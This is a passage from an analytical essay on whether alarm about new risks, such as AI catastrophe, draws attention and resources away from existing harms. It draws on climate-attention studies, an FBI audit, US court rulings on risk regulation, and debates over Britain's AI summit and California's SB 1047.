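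The findings are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. They also describe an experiment in which reminding Europeans of COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced their support for climate policies. People may therefore keep worrying about a problem while becoming less willing to support policies that address it, and a legislator is likely to care more about the loss of support.

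### A smaller share of the conversation

Attention behaves more like a fixed total. Evensen and colleagues also counted words in about 124 million British tweets. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145 percent of them contained "climate". From March to August 2020, 0.064 percent did, a fall of more than half. The fall was even steeper on Facebook in the United States, where people shared 80 percent less climate content as the virus spread in the spring of 2020 (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022, *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*). Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, when wildfires set records, and then dropped again.

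The British fall is surprisingly large. Only about 1.5 percent of tweets in those months contained "covid". If those tweets had displaced all other subjects in proportion, the share containing "climate" would have slipped from 0.145 to about 0.143 percent. Many people wrote about the pandemic without using that word, but the pandemic still seems to have reduced attention to climate change much more than attention to an average subject. Perhaps both subjects depend on the same readers and reporters. The lockdown also stopped the street protests that had kept the climate in the news.

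Coverage of a new issue doesn't always reduce coverage of related ones, though. A study of every environmental story on Swedish public television's main news programme from 1961 to 2010 found that when coverage of one kind of environmental problem surged, coverage of the others tended to rise too. Environmental stories got less coverage during wars and economic crises. A new risk may therefore compete most with unrelated subjects, and lead reporters to cover older problems of the same kind more.

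These losses can last more than a decade. According to *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?*, a study of Belgian parents, a United Nations conference in 1972 declared that the environment should dominate politics in the coming years. The economic crisis that began in 1973 quickly pushed it off the agenda, and it did not return to the top of international politics until a UN report in 1987.

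### AI's other harms in 2023

For AI, the broadest collection of evidence is still Grunewald's analysis from the end of 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction. He looked at what had happened to present harms since the alarm about extinction that spring.

| Evidence | What Grunewald found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights | Shows what governments did, not what they would have done otherwise |
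| Google searches | Searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" rose | ChatGPT could have raised them all |
| Twitter followers | Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers at least as fast as before | A follower isn't a vote or a grant |
| Charitable grants | Groups working on present harms received new grants | Grants can take many months to decide |
| Environmentalism | Little sign that climate change had made rich countries neglect air pollution | Pollution might have fallen faster without it |

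Grunewald called each kind of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim, at least so far. To deal with the ChatGPT problem, one part of the analysis used a statistical model to try to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Most estimated effects on other topics were too small to tell apart from zero. But more interest in extinction went with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and with fewer searches for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics. The model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of interest, which Grunewald admitted was false.

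The environmental comparison helps Grunewald's side less than it may seem to. Air pollution contributes to roughly a tenth of all deaths worldwide, and exposure to it in poorer countries had hardly fallen in a decade. An expert whom Grunewald cites thought that attention to climate change was not the cause. In the expert's account, rich countries turned to climate change after bringing air pollution under some control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

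*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2025, despite the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches this rare can't have taken much of the public's search time from fraud or bias. But most of these numbers predate the second wave of alarm in September 2026, which may have had a larger effect.

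Grunewald concluded that the argument over distraction is itself a distraction, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would stop quarrelling about attention. That is partly right, since any attention to extinction is wasted if extinction is practically impossible. But two officials who agree that it has a 1 percent chance could still disagree about whether ten investigators should work on it or on fraud. They would need to know what the investigators would otherwise work on.

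### Time in a legislature

The limit on hearing days applies mostly within a single committee. A science committee's hearing on dangerous AI models doesn't use up a day that another committee could spend on housing discrimination, though bills on the two issues could later compete for floor time.

May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009), in *Widespread Policy Disruption*, studied 25 years of American policy on public risks. They found that the threat of terrorism disrupted some fields but left others much as they were. Even where it captured lawmakers' attention, more policymaking did not always follow. They attribute this to policy subsystems, the established networks of committees, agencies and interest groups that each handle one subject. Each subsystem has its own routines and supporters, which protect its work when the rest of the government is preoccupied with something else.

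Present AI harms may have less of this protection. Discrimination in lending already has laws and regulators, but new problems such as deepfakes often don't, so these newer problems may depend on the same few legislators who follow AI. The bills Grunewald counted are only modest evidence that those legislators had time for everything, because introducing a bill takes far less time than passing one.

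Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a clearer case of a full agenda. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with matters related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, provided those processes and governments do deal with them.

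### Agents who stopped investigating bank fraud

The strongest evidence that a new risk can take effort away from reducing an existing harm comes from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, its director made terrorism the first priority and moved agents off ordinary crime. *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, compared the FBI's work in fiscal years before and after the change.

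| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working on traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
| Criminal cases opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
| Criminal matters sent to federal prosecutors | 22,876 | 16,725 | −27% |
| Agents working on frauds against banks of under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |

The FBI had 33 percent fewer agents on these matters, but prosecutors received only 27 percent fewer of them. The agents may have given up their least promising cases first, in which case the loss was smaller than one would expect from the drop in staff. In 2004, prosecutors may also still have been receiving cases opened in earlier years.

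How much the public lost depended on whether other agencies took over the FBI's work. Government Executive's *GAO* (2004) reported that congressional auditors had found that other agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, were making up for the FBI's absence from drug cases. Most of the 1,265 state and local police agencies that answered the inspector general's survey also said they had noticed little effect, and only 5 to 9 percent said the change had impaired their work on a given type of crime. For small bank frauds, however, no other agency had substantially filled the gap, and local police told the auditors that many of these crimes were going uninvestigated. Local forces often lacked the staff, expertise or legal authority for complicated cases.

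The priority argument depends on this kind of evidence. If the FBI had not moved these agents to terrorism, they would probably have kept investigating ordinary crime, so *f*, the share of effort that returns to the existing harm if the government drops the new task, would have been high. The FBI may still have been right to move them, because preventing one large attack could easily be worth more than solving several thousand small frauds. The audit did not try to compare the two.

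The same thing could happen at an agency that enforces laws on AI fraud if it then had to inspect dangerous models with its existing staff. The danger is greatest when a legislature gives an agency a new duty and no new money. It also depends on how much work the rule requires. Licensing every advanced model would take many hours of expert work, while requiring companies to publish their own test results would take fewer. Staff can usually move only within their own agency. If Congress cancelled a programme on AI catastrophe in the Department of Energy, its staff would not promptly move to an office that handles housing discrimination.

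### Grants and specialists

Research money is easiest to move before anyone has promised it. A government science agency with a fixed budget for AI can choose between studies of bias and studies of loss of control. A private donor who gives to prevent extinction may have no interest in bias and might otherwise fund pandemic research. In that case there may be no money to move to bias research, as with the rules that Heinzerling found had never taken effect.

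The grants in Grunewald's analysis show no drop in funding for groups that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. It gave Hanna and Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. On November 1, 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they set no timetable. Ford's grants to two groups don't represent the whole field, but they do show that the alarm didn't immediately cut off those groups' funding.

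Environmental charities have had longer to adjust to a dominant new issue, climate change. By 2009, American groups were spending $394 million of their $1.4 billion on it. The British politician Zac Goldsmith complained that "a lot of stuff slipped off the agenda". *Paving the way or crowding out?* (Boscarino, 2015) used archived websites from 1998 to 2013 to count the issues that eight large American groups said they were working on. Boscarino had expected the lists to get shorter once a group put climate change first, but they tended to get longer.

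However, a list of issues is a poor measure of effort. A group that added three campaigns and halved the staff on its existing ones would list more issues but do less for endangered birds. Boscarino also found that the groups increasingly organised their other campaigns around climate change. This may have sustained some older campaigns by giving them a new justification, but it would not help those that have little to do with the climate.

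Specialists are harder than money to move from one risk to another. An engineer who tests AI systems could probably learn to test for either bias or hacking, but a civil rights lawyer can't take over research on biological weapons, and a virologist is little use in a lending discrimination case. Dropping one programme therefore frees staff for the other only where their skills overlap. The two causes do compete for people such as engineers, at least until universities train more of them.

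### Whether worries about AI support each other

Some people go further and say that concern about one AI risk usually increases concern about others. Someone who learns of a new danger from AI has no obvious reason to think the other dangers are smaller, and may become more suspicious of the technology as a whole. In the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which fits this view. The later results were too weak to confirm it.

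Arvind Narayanan, who argued alongside Lazar and Howard in 2023 against making extinction a priority, has since said that he was wrong about distraction. He thinks the distraction he feared didn't happen, either in individual opinion or in the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, people concerned with AI ethics and people concerned with AI safety have often benefited from each other's work, starting with Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His opinion matters more because he used to hold the opposite one, but it is still one observer's reading of a few years in Washington.

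One cause can also hurt another without taking its resources. Some people who worry about extinction complain that conservative politicians came to associate the word "safety" with left-wing campaigns against bias, and stopped listening to anyone who used it. If so, work on present harms made these politicians less willing to listen to warnings about the new risk, whereas the usual complaint is that the new risk draws attention away from present harms.

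Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations and a political consultancy, tried to find out which AI harms move the public to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though it did slightly better among those under 25.

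The method forces people to choose, so no one can rate everything a ten. But because one theme can gain only if another loses, the results can't show whether being more concerned about one risk actually makes people less concerned about another. The lowest-ranked theme may still worry many people. In various polls, about 60 percent of respondents say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

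The group's proposal depends on the two kinds of concern reinforcing each other. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children so that voters demand regulation of AI, and they hope this will produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some evidence supports the first step. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The second step is less certain, because legislators alarmed about chatbots harming teenagers may pass a law that addresses only that problem. Trippenbach and colleagues already favoured this strategy on other grounds before they tested the messages, so a replication by researchers who are not planning a campaign would be useful.

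Even if public concern about one AI harm raises concern about another, an agency may not gain any staff. Legislators would first have to respond to the extra concern by voting for a larger budget. Until they do, the same number of investigators must handle more complaints about both harms.

### Records that could settle it

The FBI audit also shows that time records can measure a shift in attention better than official plans. The bureau had formally moved 1,143 positions away from traditional crime, but agents' time records showed that 2,190 fewer agents were doing that work. The official plan left out almost half of the transfer because field offices, which had orders to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed, also borrowed agents from other squads.

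An agency with a new AI mandate could keep the same kind of records. Suppose its staff spend 20,000 hours a year on fraud and discrimination, and a new law on catastrophic risk requires 6,000 hours of work. If the hours on fraud and discrimination fall to 15,000, while those at a similar agency without the mandate stay level, then 5,000 of the 6,000 hours, or 83 percent, came from work on existing harms. If the legislature pays for new staff and the hours fall only to 19,400, the share is 10 percent. The comparison with a similar agency matters because the hours might have changed without the law.

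Researchers could do the same for a legislature by counting a committee's hearing days on each subject for a few years before and after it takes on catastrophic risk. They would also need to check whether other agencies or committees took over any work it dropped, as drug investigators did for the FBI. Studying cases in which a proposed mandate failed would be just as useful, because if the priority argument is right, more time should then go to the existing harm. New York is a small counterexample, since it was slow to use its power over car speeds.

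Without waiting for these studies, a legislature can pay for the new investigators in the same bill that creates their work, and forbid the agency to take them from its fraud or discrimination teams. That would answer most of the objection from someone worried about the victims of existing harms. The money still has to come from somewhere, though, and they could fairly ask whether it would do more good spent on fraud.

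## How courts have treated the argument

American companies have often argued in court that a rule is unlawful because the government left a larger harm alone. Courts have usually answered that legislatures may choose where to start. The argument has succeeded more often when a statute allowed an agency to regulate only significant or unreasonable risks, or when the rule restricted speech.

### One step at a time

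New York City once banned advertisements on vehicles because they distracted drivers, but let businesses advertise themselves on their own delivery trucks. It also allowed the bright displays in Times Square. In *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), the US Supreme Court upheld the ban and called it "immaterial" that the city had not banned other distractions that might be greater.

Lawyers more often cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955). Oklahoma had barred opticians, who grind and fit lenses, from replacing even a broken lens without a prescription from an eye doctor or an optometrist. The law exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, and a lower court had found this unequal treatment unconstitutional. Justice William Douglas answered that reform "may take one step at a time", starting with the part of the problem that seems most acute to the legislature.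 He did not check whether Oklahoma had started with the worst part. For all the Court knew, the trade in ready-made glasses there was small or needed different rules.

Under this ordinary test, a law is valid if there is a problem to correct and a legislator could rationally think the law would help. The priority and consistency arguments fail because they are about harms the law leaves out. The displacement and small-addition arguments are about the law's own effects, but they rarely succeed either, because the judge does not add up those effects. Douglas accepted that Oklahoma's requirement might be "needless, wasteful" in many cases, but said that weighing its advantages and disadvantages was the legislature's job and that people who disliked the result should turn to the polls.

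The same test lets a government restrict new businesses while exempting established competitors. In the 1970s New Orleans banned pushcart food vendors from its French Quarter, except those who had worked there for at least eight years, and only two qualified. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), partly because newer businesses were less likely to have come to depend on the trade. Huber's complaint that American law screens new risks and tolerates old ones may be economically sound, but it would not have helped the newer vendors in court.

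Judges accept limited resources more readily as a reason for an agency not to act than as a reason to stop it from acting. Nakayama (1992) cites a 1983 dissent in which Judge Malcolm Wilkey noted that the EPA had spent $7.6 million and 150 staff-years to prevent one cancer death every 13 years. Wilkey's colleagues let the programme continue, even though he had provided figures on staff time, which the priority argument depends on and usually lacks.

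### American cars and Chinese emissions

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states and private organisations challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. They first had to show standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant helped to cause and that a ruling could at least partly relieve. The EPA argued that American cars added too little to global warming for its refusal to matter, especially since growing emissions from China and India would probably cancel out any reduction.

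The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens called it a mistake to assume that a step can never be challenged in court because it is small. Citing the Oklahoma eyeglasses case, he wrote that governments seldom solve a huge problem all at once. He also doubted that this step was small, since American transport had emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6 percent of the world's total.

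The ruling on foreign emissions concerned only whether Massachusetts could sue. It had to show that regulation would reduce its risk to some extent, and the Court gave it special consideration because it was a state. The justices did not decide whether regulating cars was worth the cost, or how small a contribution must be before an agency may ignore it.

The EPA had also argued that regulating cars was a piecemeal approach and might make it harder for the President to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions. Stevens said that the arguments, whatever their merit, had nothing to do with what Congress had told the agency to decide, which was whether the gases contributed to pollution that endangered health or welfare. These reasons might have persuaded Congress not to pass the law, but the EPA still had to follow it. The agency could refuse to act only if it found that the gases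 did not contribute to such pollution, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide.

### The benzene case

Some statutes make the size of a risk a legal question. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court considered OSHA's decision to cut the workplace limit on airborne benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure was safe and chose the lowest limit it thought industry could meet, without estimating how many workers would fall ill at the old limit.

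The Court struck down the new limit. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. The four justices wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. They left the agency to draw the line between those two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

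The remark about driving resembles what the plant manager told people at the public meeting, but the justices used it only to explain the word "safe", not to argue that workers should accept benzene because they accept cars. The test allows the small-addition argument, since a rule fails if the danger it would remove is tiny, but the number of people who die of other causes doesn't matter.

OSHA issued the same limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk. The ruling had made the agency produce better evidence, but workers had waited seven more years for the lower limit.

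### Asbestos and toothpicks

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to act against chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", using the "least burdensome" measures that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life.

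Manufacturers challenged the ban in a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, which overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith examined the products separately, and some looked far worse than the average.

| Banned product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
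| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Most of the benefit came from brakes and similar products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected asbestos deaths and cost less to regulate per life saved.

In a footnote, Smith wrote that more than a dozen Americans could be expected to die from swallowing toothpicks over the same 13 years, "more than twice" the number that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The opinion's own figures, about one toothpick death a year and about seven lives saved, give a ratio slightly under two.

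Smith offered the toothpick figure as an example of his point that the EPA regularly rejected rules that would save more lives for less money. Congress had told the agency to consider costs, so ranking rules by lives saved per dollar was relevant. But in the footnote Smith compared only the sizes of the two harms, without naming a measure that would stop people from swallowing toothpicks or saying what it would cost.

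It also measures the harm from asbestos badly, because the cancers take decades to appear and the footnote used the EPA's 13-year count. It did so even though Smith himself criticised the EPA for counting only the lives saved by the year 2000. He pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the count ended.

The case did not depend on the toothpick comparison, because Smith's main objection was that the EPA had compared a total ban with no further regulation and had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. This inflated the ban's benefits, since available controls could have saved some of the lives that the EPA credited to the ban. This is a small-addition argument about the remedy, because the ban might add little to what a cheaper rule would do.

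### Deaths from the substitutes

Smith also accepted the displacement argument. The EPA had declined to assess the products that would replace asbestos, although some were known to cause cancer. "A death is a death," he wrote, whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. He did not require the agency to test every possible substitute, but once a challenger produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, the EPA had to compare its risks with those of asbestos.

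The argument was weaker for new cars than for older ones. Nearly all new cars already had disc brakes designed without asbestos, and Smith thought a ban for new cars looked reasonable. Older cars had braking systems built for asbestos, and an engineer who had helped write a study for the EPA warned that substitute linings could cause enough skidding accidents to outweigh any health benefit. The agency had no good evidence that he was wrong.

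The court's reasoning about pipes is weaker. The most likely replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, a plastic made from a carcinogen. Smith noted an EPA estimate that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year, while the asbestos pipe ban would save only a fraction of a life. But that estimate covered all PVC production, most of which would exist with or without the ban. The relevant figure was the number of deaths caused by making the extra pipe. If the ban raised PVC production by 1 percent and deaths rose in proportion, it would cause 0.2 deaths a year, about as many as it would prevent. If production rose by 5 percent, the ban would cause one death a year. The EPA had not estimated the increase, so Smith was still right to ask for a better analysis.

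Smith upheld one part of the ban, which let the EPA prohibit future uses of asbestos, including uses in products not yet invented, even though nobody could estimate their costs and benefits.

### A ban that no court has upheld

After 1991 the EPA stopped trying to prohibit chemicals under the 1976 law, which people came to regard as a dead letter, according to Rothschild (2024). When Congress rewrote the law in 2016, it deleted the words "least burdensome" and told the agency to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. The EPA must still consider costs and the availability of substitutes when it chooses how to address the risk. Robert Sussman, a lawyer for the campaign group Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO), says in ADAO's *Tracing the Path to Progress* that Congress strengthened the law specifically so that the EPA could finally ban asbestos.

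In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies were known to import. Industry groups sued, arguing that the ban went too far. According to *asbestos ban under fire* (2025), their briefs cited the 1991 decision and its "least burdensome" rule, although Congress had removed those words from the law eight years before the ban. A steelworkers' union, doctors and health groups also sued, because they thought the ban left too many people unprotected.

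In May 2026, before the hearing, the American Chemistry Council and its allies stopped disputing the EPA's evaluation of chrysotile's risks. ADAO (2026) saw this as a sign of broad agreement on the science. But Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the companies did so because they were already complying with one of the requirements, so winning on that point would no longer have helped them.

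At the hearing on June 1, a government lawyer said that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was hard to see what the agency could ban. The judges were more concerned about whether anyone had the right to sue. "We need some standing," Judge Edith Brown Clement told the challengers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026). On November 19, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the challengers had properly shown standing.

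In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the lawyer Jon Gelman (2026) explains why each group lacked standing. The industry associations had not shown which companies were their members when they sued. The union described thousands of exposed workers but named none. Firefighters cited data showing that they get mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, at twice the rate of the general population, but the court dismissed their claim of increased risk as conjecture. Massachusetts had an easier time establishing standing in 2007, when a partial reduction in a worldwide risk was enough.

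The ban is therefore in force, but no court has approved it, and no judge in this case has said how much of the 1991 reasoning still applies after the 2016 amendment. A different panel of the same court had given some indication in September, when it overturned the EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. That rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and strictly limited the other 13, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) quotes the judges as finding "errors of law" and too little evidence.

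Jones reports that the judges faulted the EPA for assessing the chemical as a whole instead of use by use, and for assuming without enough evidence that workers wear no protective equipment. The equipment changes the baseline, because a stricter rule adds less protection if most workers already wear respirators. Smith had made a similar point in 1991, when he told the EPA to assume that the government would make reasonable efforts to enforce its own safety rules. Some workers do go without respirators, and an agency could try to prove how many. Bergeson (2026) stresses in *The East Fork Decision* that the EPA needs a robust justification for dismissing information in its own record. A small-addition argument can evidently still defeat a chemical rule, though the toothpick comparison probably carries less weight now that costs play no part in deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

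### Laws that restrict speech

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to children. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that it served a compelling purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary. California relied on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson, who had acknowledged that violent games affected children about as much as violent television did and that even a picture of a gun could have a similar effect.

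California had not restricted cartoons or pictures of guns. Justice Antonin Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive", meaning that it covered too little of the harm it was supposed to prevent. The Court therefore doubted that California was pursuing its stated purpose and suspected that it simply disapproved of video games. Barceló Aspeitia defends this form of the consistency argument, which uses inconsistency as a reason to doubt someone's motives. Courts are more willing to consider it in speech cases because a government can use a minor harm as a pretext for silencing speakers it dislikes.

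A law on speech can still address one part of a problem. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, although their committees could ask for it. In the video game case, Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid but warned judges not to assume that a new technology is basically the same as a familiar one, a warning that applies to many new risks. Stephen Breyer, by then on the Court, dissented and cited studies suggesting that interactive games might do more harm than television.

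A law against AI-generated political videos faces the same objection if it doesn't cover misleading edits and false written claims. The state could answer that a realistic fake video deceives people in a way that text does not, but it would need evidence of that. The best-known ruling on such a law, *Kohls v. Bonta*, rested mainly on other grounds. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of a California law on deceptive election media after the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris sued. He found that the law covered too much speech, including satire, and that people could answer false videos with speech of their own.

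Legislators can reduce the danger by covering the older form of the harm too. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, forbids publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Many rules on AI may not face the speech test. A requirement to protect a model's weights from theft mainly regulates conduct, while a rule about what a chatbot may say is more likely to count as a restriction on speech. Even that is unsettled, since in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

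### Legal tests and good policy

The table shows which arguments have a realistic chance under each test.

| Test | What the government has to show | Arguments that can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | A legislator could rationally think the law would help | Usually none |
| Significant risk | Existing exposure poses a significant risk that the rule would reduce | Small-addition |
| Unreasonable risk, before 2016 | The risk justifies the cost, and no less burdensome rule would be adequate | Displacement and small-addition, with priority as evidence that the cost is too high |
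| Unreasonable risk, since 2016 | The risk is unreasonable regardless of cost, and the rule goes no further than necessary | Small-addition, and displacement when the EPA chooses a remedy |
| Restrictions on the content of speech | The law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary | Consistency, as evidence of motive, and small-addition |

None of these tests measures whether a rule is a good idea. Oklahoma's eyeglasses law was valid even if it wasted people's money. Smith thought the 1989 ban on asbestos brakes for new cars looked reasonable, but it failed because the EPA had not done the required analysis. Opponents of a rule on a new risk may lose in court and still be right that the money would do more good elsewhere. Douglas left that judgement to the legislature, so a legislator can't cite his opinion as a reason not to make it.

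## How the argument has been used in AI lawmaking

Lawmakers have had to make that judgement about AI since 2023, usually without knowing what a rule on either kind of harm would achieve. People who opposed rules on catastrophic risk mostly used the priority argument, often along with objections unrelated to other harms.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 dealt mainly with extreme risks. Just before it opened, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and researchers wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity and complaining that it had marginalised people already affected by AI, such as workers fired by algorithms. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked in a speech in London whether it was not "existential" for an older person to lose their health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She also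 said that AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons required global action, so she wanted governments to deal with both existing harms and extreme risks.

The letter made a good case for changing the summit's guest list, but a weaker one for changing its subject. Its priority argument met one of its conditions because places were limited. The government had invited only about a hundred people, so inviting a technology executive left one fewer place for a trade unionist. But dropping the discussion of extreme risks would have done little for the dismissed workers, because the summit could not pass employment laws. Its main results were a joint declaration and an agreement that governments would test some new models.

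In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's focus by comparing it with climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison is fair for a virus designed with AI, which could spread to every country, but it is a less convincing reason to leave out biased software, which companies also sell across borders.

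Swoboda and colleagues also criticise how Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, talked about the summit. Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could be immediate without threatening extinction, so it fits neither side of that contrast. The same confusion came up in California the next year.

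### Lofgren's letter against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

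Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the clearest priority argument against the bill. In a letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that it was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, made a similar complaint to KQED. A group of organisations went further in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. They called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties, and the damage to California's economy "all too real".

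The lack of past casualties proves little here. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so nobody could have recorded any harm from them. The economic damage was also a forecast, since the bill had not taken effect. Lofgren cited Kapoor and colleagues for the lack of evidence, but they had said that the studies they criticised might still be right.

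In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) rejected the word "existential" and said the bill was about severe but tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. He added that California's legislature usually considers bills one at a time and doesn't expect any single bill to solve every part of a problem. The legislature had started the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still under consideration. He listed nine of them, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions.

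This is a good answer to the complaint that SB 1047 ignored other harms, since nobody expects a law on burglary to cover bank fraud. But it only partly answers the priority argument, because 30 bills still compete for legislators' time and the governor's approval.

If any of Lofgren's other objections was right, the bill needed changing even if AI caused no other harm. She thought the bill relied on safety standards that did not exist yet, that it would discourage companies from publishing their models, and that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off. Wiener replied that federal draft guidance already existed and that a developer would not have to be able to shut down a model it no longer possessed. The Nation (2024) added that the bill only required developers to consider such guidance, not to follow it.

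### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave several reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, but did not consider whether a system worked in a risky setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
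- It was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.
- It might hold back useful innovation.

Newsom came closest to the priority argument when he mentioned more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He offered them as examples of evidence-based policy and did not say that known risks were larger or should come first. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. Citing the veto as a decision to put present harms first therefore attributes to Newsom an argument he did not make.

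Newsom's point about smaller models resembles the consistency argument, since he objected that the bill restricted one danger and left a similar one alone. By itself, this point supports a broader law. It would support having no law only if large models were a minor part of the danger or if passing the bill really would make people relax, and he gave no evidence of either.

### Where California's effort went

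The veto could not have made time for bills on present harms, because the legislature had finished its session four weeks earlier. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024) counted 17 new laws on generative AI. Some dealt with serious harms, such as sexually explicit deepfakes and insurers' use of AI to decide what treatment to cover. Others only defined AI in state law or set up a working group on its use in schools. Another required the state's emergency office to assess threats to infrastructure, which Newsom's office said included threats that could cause mass casualties. The number of laws is therefore a poor measure of how much the state did about present harms.

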